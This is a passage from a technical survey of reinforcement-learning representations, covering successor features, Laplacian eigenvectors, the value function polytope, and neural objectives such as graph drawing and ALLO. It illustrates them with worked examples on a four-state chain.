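where ∂ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The second term is a TD error for the target s₂. The first raises the density at s′, the state the agent did reach. Every transition reaches some target, so every transition is informative, however large the space. Writing the density as a dot product F(s)·B(s₂) leads to the forward-backward representations of *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021).

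### The same eigenvectors as the Laplacian

The successor representation is the resolvent, so it shares its eigenvectors with P^π. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, write out the link to the normalised Laplacian for a uniformly random policy. An eigenvalue σ of M corresponds to the Laplacian eigenvalue

1 − (1 − 1/σ)/γ,

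which on the chain turns 2.75 into 0.293, the second Laplacian eigenvalue. Up to the degree factor, the smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors are thus the top eigenvectors of M. This is convenient, because sampling noise disturbs the largest eigenvalues of a matrix less than the smallest. An agent can also learn M by TD from raw transitions, without building a graph or ignoring the direction of its steps.

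The match holds when P^π is symmetric and, more generally, when the process is reversible, meaning it looks the same run backwards. Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, show that M then has real eigenvectors, which are perpendicular when each state is weighted by how often it is visited. Otherwise the eigenvectors of M and of the symmetrised Laplacian differ, and the eigenvectors of M may not be able to fit a value function. For the policy that always moves right, the only eigenvectors are the constant and a vector that is nonzero in state 1 alone. Every combination of them gives states 2, 3 and 4 the same value, so none fits V* = (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10).

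Singular vectors always exist, but Lyle and Rowland warn that those of P^π can differ from those of M. For the always-right policy, the top left singular vector of P^π is (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), while that of M is proportional to (7.42, 8.22, 9.07, 10), which is close to V*.

*The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposes that place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location, encode the successor representation, and that grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, encode its eigenvectors. The theory explains why place fields stop at barriers and why, on a track the animal runs in one direction, they stretch opposite to the direction of travel. It also reproduces the finding that grids align with the walls of square enclosures but not with those of circular ones. Two predictions fit the data less well. Place fields should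 grow near rewards, but in one experiment they stayed about the same size. In rectangular rooms, the eigenvectors can have different spacings along the two walls, but real grids mostly don't.

### When successor features need no learning

Usually ψ(s) depends on the features of every state the agent may visit after s, so the agent can't compute it from φ(s) alone. It can if the span of φ is invariant under P^π. In that case P^πΦ = ΦK for some d × d matrix K, and each further step multiplies by K again, so

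Ψ = Φ + γP^πΦ + γ²(P^π)²Φ + … = Φ(I + γK + γ²K² + …) = Φ(I − γK)^-1,

where Ψ has the successor features of each state as its rows. One fixed matrix turns φ(s) into ψ(s) in every state. The converse also holds. If Ψ = ΦA for some matrix A, then multiplying both sides by I − γP^π shows that P^πΦ is again a combination of the features. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a close relative of this result, in which each action has its own matrix.

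K is the matrix that Parr and colleagues' linear model would fit, and here that model predicts the features without error. The values Ψw are then linear in φ, with weights (I − γK)^-1 w, which is the TD fixed point. Successor features with an invariant span therefore can't represent any value function that φ can't. Their advantage is that the agent can compute value weights from reward weights with a formula instead of by bootstrapping.

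When the base features are eigenvectors, K is diagonal and each successor feature is its base feature multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ). On the chain, this factor is 10 for the constant eigenvector and 2.75 for the second, so the second eigenvector (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65) becomes (−1.80, −0.74, 0.74, 1.80). These values satisfy the Bellman equation in state 1, where −0.65 plus 0.9 times the average of −1.80 and −0.74 is −1.80, up to rounding.

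### A grid with moving goals

Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, built an agent on this formula. It computes the eigenvectors for one fixed reference policy, the uniform random walk, and learns only w, by regressing each immediate reward on the features. It then picks the action with the highest value under the random walk:

argmax over a of the sum over i of wᵢ φᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γλᵢ).

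When the goal moves, only w has to change. The features remain valid as the agent's behaviour changes because the reference policy stays fixed.

The features must describe state-action pairs. Suppose the agent used the constant and the second eigenvector of the chain as state features. Their span is invariant under the random walk but not under the action "step right". That action turns the second eigenvector into (−0.27, 0.27, 0.65, 0.65), which is outside the span. The value of stepping right depends on this vector, so the features can represent the random walk's state values but not its action values.

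Giving each action its own weights doesn't help here, because the agent fits them to immediate rewards. If the chain gave a reward only for stepping into state 4, no step left would be rewarded, so the weights for "left" would be zero and the agent would value it at zero in every state. Mahadevan and Maggioni could copy their state features once per action because they fitted the weights to long-term values. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues instead build a graph whose nodes are state-action pairs, with an edge from (s, a) to every pair available in the state that a leads to. They symmetrise its transition matrix, so the formula is exact for a walk that follows edges in both directions and approximate for the random walk.

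The test used a 12 by 12 grid with 84 free cells and four actions, giving 336 state-action pairs. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The goal switched between two locations every 250,000 steps, and each location was used twice. The test compared four agents, including SimpleSF, which learns successor features from pixels using one loss for values and another for predicting rewards.

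| Agent | Input | Prepared beforehand | Learned during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Pixels | Nothing | All network weights |
| SimpleSF | Pixels | Nothing | Features, successor features, w |
| Offline spectral agent | Pixels | 128 eigenvectors from a million random steps, and a network that outputs them | w |
| Online spectral agent | Number of the current cell | Nothing | Graph, 128 eigenvectors, w |

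Over five runs, both spectral agents came close to the maximum return early in the first task, and their returns dipped only briefly when the goal changed. DQN and SimpleSF learned the first goal but lost most of their return each time the goal moved. The online agent did best when it weighted all observed transitions equally, which recovers the random walk. If transitions are instead weighted by how often the agent made them, the features depend on its behavior.

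Côté-Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The offline agent starts with a complete description of the maze, and the online agent is given its current cell, while DQN and SimpleSF receive only pixels. SimpleSF also updated w only once every 16 steps, with a learning rate 300 times smaller than the spectral agents'. This may account for part of its slow recovery, although the rates aren't directly comparable because its features have a different scale. The 128 features also outnumber the free cells, and an agent given its cell could store the successor representation of all 336 state-action pairs. The experiment is good evidence for separating the dynamics from the reward, but little evidence of how well a few eigenvectors compress a large problem.

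Acting greedily on the random walk's values is one step of policy improvement. With a single positive reward and deterministic moves, one improvement is enough for the agent to reach the goal. A state's value is the average over its actions, so the best action is worth at least as much as the state. Unless that action reaches the goal, it is worth γ times the value of the next state, so the value must grow by a factor of at least 1/γ with each move. Because the values are bounded, the agent eventually reaches the goal. In this maze, the exact values also give a shortest path from every cell, and Côté-Gauthier and colleagues attribute the small shortfall in return to the approximations.

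The guarantee fails when rewards can be both positive and negative. Their example is a mouse whose cheese lies beyond a corridor lined with lava. A random walker in the corridor usually ends up in the lava, so the random policy's values fall as the mouse nears the entrance. A mouse that acts greedily on those values stays away, even though it could walk straight through. They removed the lava tiles from the original version of their grid for this reason.

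The same thing happens on the chain if the reward in state 3 is −2 per step. The random walk's values in states 1, 2 and 3 are −2.21, −2.70 and −3.80, so an agent that starts in state 1 and acts greedily on them stays there and earns nothing. Always moving right would earn 5.67. The agent would leave state 1 if its store included the successor features of the always-right policy, but it would have to find that policy first.

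## Which features are best when the task is not known in advance?

An agent with only d features cannot represent everything, so the best features depend on what it will later need to represent. If the reward is fixed but the best policy is unknown, the features have to fit the values of many policies, and if the reward itself is unknown, they have to fit many rewards. These two assumptions lead to different features, even on the four-state chain.

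### The polytope of value functions

In *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues (2019) prove that, for a fixed reward, the value functions of all policies form a polytope. Their basic tool is the line theorem, which states that if two policies differ in only one state, the value functions of their mixtures lie on a straight line segment, along which the values in all states rise or fall together.

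This is because changing the policy in one state changes one row of P^π. The new value function minus the old one equals the resolvent times a vector that is zero except at the changed state. The difference is therefore a multiple of one column of the resolvent, and that column has no negative entries.

On the chain, suppose the agent follows the random walk except in state 3, where it steps right with probability p. With p = 0 the values are (0, 0, 0, 1.82), and with p = 1 they are (3.62, 4.42, 6.21, 6.90). The ordinary random walk has p = 1/2, and its values lie on the line segment between these two vectors, 42% of the way from the first to the second rather than halfway.

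Dadashi and colleagues apply the theorem one state at a time to show that every value function is a weighted average of the value functions of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. The polytope can intersect itself. One of its corners is V*, whose value in every state is at least as high as that of any other point. The chain's 16 deterministic policies have only eight different value functions. For instance, every policy that stays in state 4 and steps left in state 3 has the values (0, 0, 0, 10).

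### The worst case

Bellemare and colleagues look for the features whose largest error over the whole polytope is as small as possible:

minimise over Φ the maximum over π of ‖V̂^π − V^π‖²,

where V̂^π is the projection of V^π onto the span of the features. The squared distance to a plane is a convex function, so it is largest at a corner of the polytope's convex hull. The maximum over infinitely many policies therefore reduces to a maximum over these corners, each of which is the value function of a deterministic policy. Bellemare and colleagues call them adversarial value functions. A small worst-case error also limits how far least-squares policy iteration can end up from V*, a guarantee that features fitted to a single value function don't give.

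With the constant and the position on the chain as features, the value function with the largest error is (0, 0, 0, 10). The best straight line through it is (−2, 1, 4, 7), with a total squared error of 30, compared with 0.25 for the random walk and 0.009 for V*. Few agents would need that value function, because it belongs to a policy that stays at the reward but never moves there from another state.

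The error of this fit is δ = (2, −1, −4, 3), and (0, 0, 0, 10) is the value function that maximises δᵀV. Bellemare and colleagues call such a δ an interest function, since it gives each state a positive or negative weight. If all the weights are positive, the maximiser is V*. Otherwise the best policy depends on a flow d, which satisfies a Bellman equation run backwards:

d = δ + γ(P^π)ᵀ d.

The policy takes the action with the highest value in states where the flow is positive and the action with the lowest value where it is negative. On the chain, the policy that steps left in states 1 to 3 and stays in state 4 has the flow (−21.4, −4.6, −4, 30). State 1 has a positive weight but a negative flow, because its flow includes the negative weights of agents that start in states 2 and 3 and move there.

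This also limits the number of adversarial value functions. The sign of the flow in each state determines whether the Bellman equation takes a maximum or a minimum there, and each sign pattern gives an equation with exactly one solution. With n states there are 2^n sign patterns, so there are at most 2^n adversarial value functions. For a grid with 104 states and four actions, this limit is about 10^31, compared with about 10^62 deterministic policies.

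Bellemare and colleagues prove that finding even one value function that maximises δᵀV can be NP-hard. They do this by encoding minimum set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. Each element is a state with weight 1 in δ, from which the agent can move to any set that contains the element. Each set is a state with weight −1/4, from which the agent can move to a good state or a bad one. The total δᵀV goes up by 1/2 for each element from which the agent reaches the good state, and down by 1/4 for each set it uses to get there. The best policy therefore covers all the elements with as few sets as possible.

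### The average case

The problem becomes easy if we replace the maximum with an average over value functions V drawn from a distribution of our choice. Let the features u₁, …, u_d be perpendicular unit vectors. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of V is the squared length of its projection plus the squared error. Minimising the average error is therefore the same as maximising

u₁ᵀCu₁ + … + u_dᵀCu_d, where C is the average of VVᵀ.

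The eigenvectors of C with the d largest eigenvalues attain the maximum. These are the principal components of the distribution (without subtracting its mean), and any other solution has the same span unless there are tied eigenvalues. A deep network that predicts several value functions from one shared last layer minimises an error of this type if its targets are fixed. Under TD learning the targets change during training, which can change the result.

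If each task is to evaluate the uniformly random policy with a reward of 1 in a single state, and there is one task per state, then the value functions are the columns of the resolvent M. C is therefore proportional to MMᵀ, and its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of M. When P^π is symmetric, these are the proto-value functions. An agent that uses proto-value functions is in effect preparing to evaluate the random policy for every possible goal state, with all goals equally likely. On the chain, the four eigenvalues of MMᵀ are 100, 7.56, 1 and 0.37, so the best two features miss 1.3% of the total squared value over the four goals.

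The features change with the tasks. If the tasks are the eight corners of the chain's polytope, with the reward always in state 4, the top component is (0.17, 0.37, 0.57, 0.71) instead of the constant vector. Its entries increase towards the reward because those of most corners do.

### Four rooms

Bellemare and colleagues compared three choices of task in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, where reaching the goal in one corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units and 16 output features learned to predict one of these:

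| Value functions to predict | Number | What the 16 features looked like |
|---|---|---|
| The uniformly random policy | 1 | The value function or its negative, roughly the distance to the goal |
| Random deterministic policies | 1,000 | Worse still, with little structure |
| Adversarial value functions for random δ | 1,000 | Paths between distant states, and rooms or parts of rooms |

The value functions of random deterministic policies were poor training tasks because almost none of these policies reach the goal. An agent that follows one usually gets stuck in a loop or against a wall, so the value is zero nearly everywhere. The adversarial value functions come from policies that seek the goal from some states and avoid it from others, and the network can learn more from them.

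Bellemare and colleagues then used the features to learn a policy, with varying numbers of features and 20 runs for each. Features from the single value function did not lead to a good policy, even when there were many. Features from adversarial value functions did about as well as proto-value functions, and improved with the number of tasks. This is a modest result, since proto-value functions do not need the reward. The comparison also left out the features from random deterministic policies. To find the adversarial value functions, they used the exact transition matrix and stored each policy in a table, and an agent with that information could compute V* directly. They say that the algorithm has limited practical relevance in its present form.

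### Only the values the agent will pass through

In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent does not need to fit the whole polytope. As an agent improves its policy, it passes through a sequence of value functions, which they call the value-improvement path. Each value function is at least as high as the last in every state, and the sequence ends at the optimum. The path is usually far smaller than the polytope. For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, even when exponentially many policies would be improvements.

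On the chain, policy iteration from the random walk reaches the policy that always moves right in one improvement step, so two features can represent both value functions on the path exactly. If the agent instead starts from the policy that always moves left, and changes an action only when another is strictly better, the value functions on the path are (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 9, 10), (0, 8.1, 9, 10) and V*. Representing them exactly takes four features, so the best features depend on the initial policy.

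Dabney and colleagues adapt a result by Munos to show why the path matters. If the features fit every value function that approximate policy iteration produces to within ε, in suitably weighted norms, the long-run loss in action values is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)².

The bound is 180ε for γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε for γ = 0.99, so it is more useful for identifying what the features have to fit than for predicting performance.

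The agent can't train on future value functions because it doesn't have them yet. Dabney and colleagues instead train the features on past ones, hoping that future ones will be similar. This can fail when reward is sparse, because value spreads backwards from the goal into states where earlier value functions were flat. On the longer path above, for example, the first two value functions are zero in states 1 and 2, so no combination of them can represent the next one, which is positive in state 2.

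The experiment added linear outputs to the last hidden layer of Double DQN and trained each version for 200 million frames on 57 Atari games. In one version, the extra outputs predicted the values of the agent's recent policies, taken from old target networks. In another, they tracked the current values at different learning rates, which produces mixtures of past and present estimates without storing old networks. Two more versions used random reward functions. One predicted the best values for those rewards, and the other predicted how well the resulting policies would do on the game's real reward.

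To measure the features, they saved the network every 2 million frames and fitted linear functions of its features to the value functions of the 15 snapshots before it and the 15 after. The two versions based on past values fitted future value functions best and scored highest, with about double the mean and median score of plain Double DQN. Of the four additions, predicting the values of random rewards did worst overall, but it did best on some games where exploration is hard. Adding the mixture outputs to Rainbow, a stronger agent, raised the mean score but didn't change the median.

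The relationship between fit and score is less certain than the ranking suggests. Across training snapshots, the correlation between the error on future values and the agent's later score was −0.995 for the version with past policies and −0.895 for the one with mixtures, but only −0.52 for plain Double DQN and +0.37 for the version that predicted random rewards. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate across these snapshots. Dabney and colleagues point out that better agents tend to have better features, so the analysis can't show which causes the other.

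### When the reward is unknown

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) fixes a reference policy π₀ and lets the reward vary. The agent projects each new reward onto its d features of state-action pairs and uses their successor features under π₀ to estimate the action values Q̂. It then multiplies π₀'s probability of each action by exp(Q̂/T) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The best features give the resulting policy the highest return, averaged over rewards.

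The return here includes a penalty for departing from π₀, equal at each step to T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. When T is large, the agent's gain over π₀ is, up to an error of order 1/T²,

(‖A‖² − ‖Â − A‖²) / (2T(1 − γ)).

The advantage function A is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions π₀ takes in the same state, and Â is the agent's estimate of A. The norms weight each state-action pair by how often π₀ visits it. An error in Q̂ that is the same for every action in a state does not affect the gain.

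Ollivier considers three families of random rewards. In the first, each state-action pair has an independent Gaussian reward. In the second, the agent has to reach a single goal drawn from the pairs that π₀ visits. In the third, there are a random number of scattered rewards, each with a random size and sign. For all three families, the best features are the rewards whose advantage functions are largest relative to the size of the reward.

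He takes the agreement as a sign that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact task model. But the agreement also follows from the mathematics, because the average gain depends on the rewards only through the average of rrᵀ, much as the principal components depended on the average of VVᵀ. This matrix is the same for the first two families. For the third, it is a multiple of that matrix plus a matrix whose entries are all equal. The added matrix doesn't change the best features, because a reward that is equal everywhere favours no action. None of the families makes nearby states more likely to have similar rewards. If real tasks have smooth rewards, the average of rrᵀ is different, and the best features may be too.

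We cannot identify these features from the Bellman error. Q̂ is the exact value of the projected reward, so its Bellman error is the part of the reward that the projection missed. For the first two families, the expected squared Bellman error is the number of state-action pairs minus d, whatever the features are. On the chain, which has eight pairs, any three independent features have an expected squared error of 5.

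### Long and short horizons

In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, the best features are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

Δ^-1 + (Δ^-1)*,

where Δ = I − γP is the Laplacian of the reference policy on state-action pairs. The star denotes the same time-reversal as M^-1PᵀM did for the directed Laplacian. At γ = 1, Δ has an inverse only on functions that average zero, which is enough here because constant rewards don't matter. For γ between 0 and 1, the operator has a further term, −(1 − γ²)(Δ^-1)*Δ^-1.

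On the chain, the effect is easiest to see for rewards that depend only on the state. If the reward is an eigenvector of the random walk with eigenvalue λ, the squared size of the advantage function is

γ²(1 − λ²)/(1 − γλ)²

times that of the reward. The denominator comes from the resolvent weight, and 1 − λ² measures how much the pattern differs between the two states the agent can step to.

| Reward | Squared size of the value function, γ = 0.9 | Squared size of the advantage function, γ = 0.9 | Squared size of the advantage function, γ = 0.1 |
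|---|---|---|---|
| Constant eigenvector | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second eigenvector | 7.56 | 3.06 | 0.0058 |
| Third eigenvector | 1 | 0.81 | 0.0100 |
| Fourth eigenvector | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.0044 |

The constant eigenvector accounts for most of the value function but does not help in choosing actions. The ranking of the other eigenvectors depends on the horizon, with the smoothest of them first at γ = 0.9 and the third eigenvector first at γ = 0.1.

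At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the agent needs to know which action gives the higher reward in its current state. Ollivier shows that in a deterministic environment the best features are then the eigenvectors of P\*P with the smallest eigenvalues. On the chain, these are the functions whose values for left and right average to zero in every state, which makes them the least smooth functions possible. Proto-value functions that depend only on the state can't distinguish between the actions.

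### Why these are not the Laplacian eigenvectors

The usual Laplacian features are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the sum of Δ and its time-reversal. Ollivier instead inverts Δ first, then adds the inverse to its time-reversal. The two procedures give the same features if the process is reversible, but processes on state-action pairs rarely are. On the chain, an agent can step right from state 2 and then right from state 3, but it cannot take these two steps consecutively in the opposite order. Ollivier gives the example of a moving body, which would have to reverse its velocity with a single action to return to its previous state in one step.

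The Laplacian and Ollivier's operator can order the same features very differently. Suppose that P and its time-reversal have the same eigenvectors, and compare a pattern with eigenvalue 0.8 to one with eigenvalue 0.9 + 0.3i. A complex eigenvalue means that the dynamics carry the pattern around a loop. The Laplacian uses only the real part, so it puts the second pattern first. At γ = 1, Ollivier's operator gives the two patterns eigenvalues of 10 and 2, reversing the order. The second pattern changes little from one step to the next, but over a long run its positive and negative rewards largely cancel.

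The theory's main limitation is its strong pull towards the reference policy. With T = 10 on the chain, the agent in state 3 steps right with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the formula is reliable only when changes to the policy are about this small. The theory does not guarantee that the same features are best for an agent that abandons the reference policy. Ollivier also gives no algorithm for learning the features.

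### A method for learning them

Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, provide a learning algorithm and change what the features have to represent. They split the advantage into an immediate part, which is how much more immediate reward an action gives than the average action, and a delayed part, which comes from the states the action leads to. The agent computes the immediate part directly from the reward, so the features represent only the delayed part. They prove that the top singular vectors of the map from rewards to delayed advantages are the best features both on average and in the worst case. Those two criteria led to different problems for the polytope, but here the possible rewards fill a ball, which has no corners.

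Compressing the immediate and delayed parts together has a drawback called a spectral floor. On the chain with γ = 0.9 and rewards on state-action pairs, the full map has four squared singular values, 4.06, 1.81, 1.15 and 1. Each is the delayed value plus 1, because the immediate part passes through unchanged. With three features, the worst-case squared error is still 1. Without the immediate part, the values are 3.06, 0.81, 0.15 and 0, so three features represent the delayed part exactly. If the features only have to handle state-based rewards, the immediate part is zero and there is no floor.

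Tang and colleagues trained two networks by temporal differences, one for the current state-action pair and one for future pairs. In three small environments, they measured how much of the possible improvement over the data-gathering policy each method achieved. On the first set of tasks in a four-room grid, their features captured 51% of it, forward-backward representations 77% and Laplacian features 0%. On held-out tasks, the figures were 64%, 39% and 7%, respectively. Across four continuous control domains, their method came first or second on average, although another method scored 619 to its 445 in the simulated walker domain.

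The weak Laplacian results are surprising because Laplacian features and forward-backward representations performed best on average in the benchmark by Touati and colleagues. Ollivier suggests they did so because they come closest to his optimum.

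## How is a neural network trained to output these eigenvectors?

So far we have computed the eigenvectors by decomposing a matrix. This takes on the order of n³ operations for n states, and *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) describes this as the barrier that learning from samples overcomes. The four-state chain needs few operations, but a million states, as in the Blockers game, would need about 10^18, and a continuous state space has no finite matrix to decompose. The agent would also have to know the transition probabilities. A neural network that takes a state and outputs its entries in the first d eigenvectors avoids these problems. To train one, we need a loss that the eigenvectors minimise and that an agent can estimate from stored transitions.

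### The graph drawing objective

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, took such a loss from a method for drawing graphs, which places strongly connected nodes close together on the page. If f₁, …, f_d are the network's outputs, the graph drawing objective is

G = ½ × average over transitions (s, s′) of the sum over k of [f_k(s) − f_k(s′)]².

G is the Laplacian's quadratic form, summed over the outputs and written as an average over the agent's experience. If each output has an average square of 1 and each pair of different outputs has an average product of 0, the smallest possible G is λ₁ + … + λ_d, the sum of the d smallest Laplacian eigenvalues. The first d eigenvectors attain this minimum. On the chain, the Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0.293, 1 and 1.707. With d = 2, the minimum is 0 + 0.293 = 0.293, and the eigenvectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1.31, −0.54, 0.54, 1.31)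 attain it.

The agent can estimate G from any batch of stored transitions without building the Laplacian. This also holds when steps are irreversible, in which case G belongs to the averaged Laplacian of Giorgi and colleagues.

Without the conditions on the outputs, the network could output the same constant everywhere and reach G = 0. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty, b times the sum over j and k of (average of f_j f_k − δ_jk)², where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The square of a batch average overestimates the square of the true average, so they draw two independent states u and v and multiply the two deviations together. Summed over j and k, the penalty becomes

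b × average over u and v of [(φ(u)·φ(v))² − |φ(u)|² − |φ(v)|² + d],

where φ(u) is the vector of all d outputs at u. G pulls the vectors of consecutive states together. The penalty pushes the vectors of unrelated states towards right angles and keeps them from shrinking to zero.

A penalty doesn't enforce a constraint exactly, so the network's outputs can be too short. If an output is an eigenvector scaled by c, it adds c²λ + b(c² − 1)² to the loss, which is smallest at c² = 1 − λ/(2b). With b = 1, the output for the chain's second eigenvector is 92% of the correct length. If b is less than half of λ, the output shrinks to zero.

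Wu and colleagues tested the method on a four-room grid with data from a random policy. The network's input was the cell's number, its coordinates or an image of the grid. They compared the method with two earlier ones by Machado and colleagues, which decompose a smaller matrix built from sampled transitions or from learned successor representations. The new method came closer to the true eigenvectors, especially with coordinates or images as input. But Wu and colleagues made the outputs orthonormal before scoring them, so the score measured only how closely the outputs' span matched that of the true eigenvectors.

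### Rotated solutions

The graph drawing objective determines only the span of the eigenvectors. On the chain, for example, we can replace the two eigenvectors with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. This gives (−0.22, 0.32, 1.09, 1.63) and its mirror image. Neither vector is an eigenvector, but the pair satisfies both conditions and G is still 0.293. For any d, rotating the first d eigenvectors changes neither G nor the penalty.

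Rotating the eigenvectors does not affect a linear value estimate, which depends only on their span, or the distances between the states' feature vectors. Rotation matters when an agent uses the eigenvectors one at a time, for example as separate exploration rewards, or needs each one's eigenvalue to compute successor features by formula.

*Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) breaks the tie by giving the first output the largest weight in G, the second a smaller weight, and so on. The paper proves that if the weights strictly decrease and the d eigenvalues are all different, the only minimum is the eigenvectors in order, up to sign. The table shows the effect on the chain with weights 2 and 1.

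| Outputs | G without weights | G with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, then second eigenvector | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Their sum and difference | 0.293 | 0.439 |
| Second eigenvector, then constant | 0.293 | 0.586 |

They trained networks with 10 outputs on two grid worlds and two continuous navigation tasks, using data from a random policy. They measured accuracy as the absolute cosine similarity between each output and the corresponding true eigenvector, averaged over the outputs, so a perfect score is 1. The scores are means over three runs.

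| Environment | Input | Graph drawing | With decreasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridRoom | Coordinates | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GridRoom | Image | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| GridMaze | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| GridMaze | Image | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| PointRoom (continuous) | Coordinates | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| PointMaze (continuous) | Coordinates | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The unweighted objective may have found a good span in all six cases, despite the poor scores in the middle column. A network that found exactly the right span but rotated it at random would score 0.26 on average in 10 dimensions.

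### Stop-gradients and dual variables

In *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) found that the weighted objective was sensitive to the penalty weight b. The best b differed between environments, and earlier work had chosen it by comparing the network's outputs with the true eigenvectors, which an agent does not have.

They attribute the failures to rotations of the eigenvectors, which they argue are still equilibrium points of gradient descent once a penalty replaces the constraints. But the corollary they prove states only that the constraints do not hold exactly at any equilibrium. With the weights d, d − 1, …, 1 that Wang and colleagues used, the weighted loss is a sum of unweighted losses, one for the first output, one for the first two, and so on. If b is large enough, the true eigenvectors, shortened as above, minimise all of these at once. The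 minimum is therefore correct apart from the eigenvectors' lengths, and the failures more likely come from the difficulty of reaching it with sampled gradients.

Their alternative is the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective, or ALLO, which changes the penalty in three ways:

1. The penalty on outputs j and k, with k < j, treats output k as a constant. Output j has to become perpendicular to the earlier outputs, while they ignore it. The first output therefore looks for the smoothest function of all, the second for the smoothest function perpendicular to the first, and so on.
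2. A dual variable β_jk multiplies each deviation (average of f_j f_k − δ_jk) and is added to the loss. The network descends the gradient while the dual variables ascend it, so they keep changing until the constraints hold exactly.
3. The penalty weight b rises during training.

The dual variables also give the eigenvalues. When the first output u₁ has settled, its gradient is zero, so 2Lu₁ + β₁₁u₁ = 0, which is the eigenvector equation with eigenvalue −β₁₁/2. On the chain, the dual variable of the second output would settle at −0.586, which is −2 times the second eigenvalue, 0.293.

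Any set of eigenvectors in any order satisfies these equations. Gomez and colleagues prove that only the smoothest ones in the right order are stable, provided that no eigenvalue repeats and b is greater than 2. For example, if the first output settled on the chain's second eigenvector, any small component of the constant eigenvector in it would grow, because the constant eigenvector has a smaller eigenvalue.

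They tested ALLO on 12 grid worlds with 11 outputs, a million random transitions and 60 random seeds. For the weighted objective, they used the b that had worked best for it in three of these grids. The weighted objective failed completely on the two smallest mazes and partly on the two largest grids. ALLO came close to the true eigenvectors everywhere except in GridRoomSym-4, where it still did better than the weighted objective. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 grids. ALLO's eigenvalues were also more accurate than those estimated from the weighted objective's outputs.

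In an ablation on one maze, the stop-gradients and the rising b both helped, but removing the dual variables made no difference to the eigenvectors. An agent that doesn't need the eigenvalues may therefore be able to do without the dual variables, though Gomez and colleagues conjecture that these variables add stability in larger environments.

### An objective without a penalty weight

A later method has nothing to tune. Ryu, Zhou and Wornell (2025), in *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition*, took a loss that chemists devised in the 1990s to compute electron states. For a single output v and a matrix A, it is

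−(2 − |v|²) vᵀAv.

If v is an eigenvector of A with length c and eigenvalue a, the loss is −(2 − c²)c²a. For any positive a, this is smallest at c = 1, so the loss gives v length 1 without a penalty. If a is negative, the loss falls without limit as c grows. Transition matrices can have negative eigenvalues, as the chain's does, so Ryu and colleagues replaced the transition matrix P with P + I, which has the same eigenvectors but eigenvalues between 0 and 2. To get the eigenvectors in order, they either add up the losses for the first output, the first two outputs, and so on, or use stop-gradients.

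On the grid worlds from the ALLO experiments, with a million transitions each, the method did about as well as ALLO. Both had trouble with the same four grids, GridMaze-26, GridMaze-32, GridRoom-32 and GridRoom-64, where some neighbouring eigenvalues are almost equal. Ryu and colleagues point out that a low cosine similarity on these grids need not mean that learning failed. When two eigenvalues are almost equal, a mixture of their eigenvectors is almost as smooth as either one, and the learned features can still span the right subspace. The gap that matters for value estimates is between the eigenvalues of the last eigenvector kept and the first one dropped, as in the bound on estimation error.

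*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) uses ALLO to learn features for planning. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) describes ALLO as a method for a single graph, so an agent that moves to a new maze would have to train again. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) keeps the simpler graph drawing objective and applies it to state-action pairs to measure the distance between them.

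### Proto-value networks

All of these experiments used grid worlds or simple navigation tasks. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) used value prediction to approach the same eigenvectors and applied the method to Atari games. The method builds on the result from the last section that predicting the random policy's values for every single-state reward leads to the proto-value functions.

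Because the same screen rarely appears twice in a video game, Farebrother and colleagues reward sets of states instead of single states, as in the successor measure. They prove that the best features then span the successor measure's top singular vectors. When P^π is symmetric, the size of the sets does not affect these vectors, as long as every set of a given size is equally likely. On the chain, rewarding each of the six pairs of states changes the eigenvalues from 100, 7.56, 1 and 0.37 to 600, 15.1, 2 and 0.74, but the eigenvectors and their order stay the same.

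The training procedure has three steps:

1. Each of 100 random networks turns a screen into a number. The task's reward is 1 if that number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold adjusts until the reward occurs on a chosen fraction of screens, similar to how often Atari games give rewards.
2. A large convolutional network, the encoder, learns from recorded play to predict the value of the random policy for every task and action. For task i, the target is rᵢ(s) + γ × the average over all next actions of the current prediction at s′. The game's own reward plays no part.
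3. The encoder is then frozen, and a new linear output layer learns to play by DQN's update rule, using the real reward.

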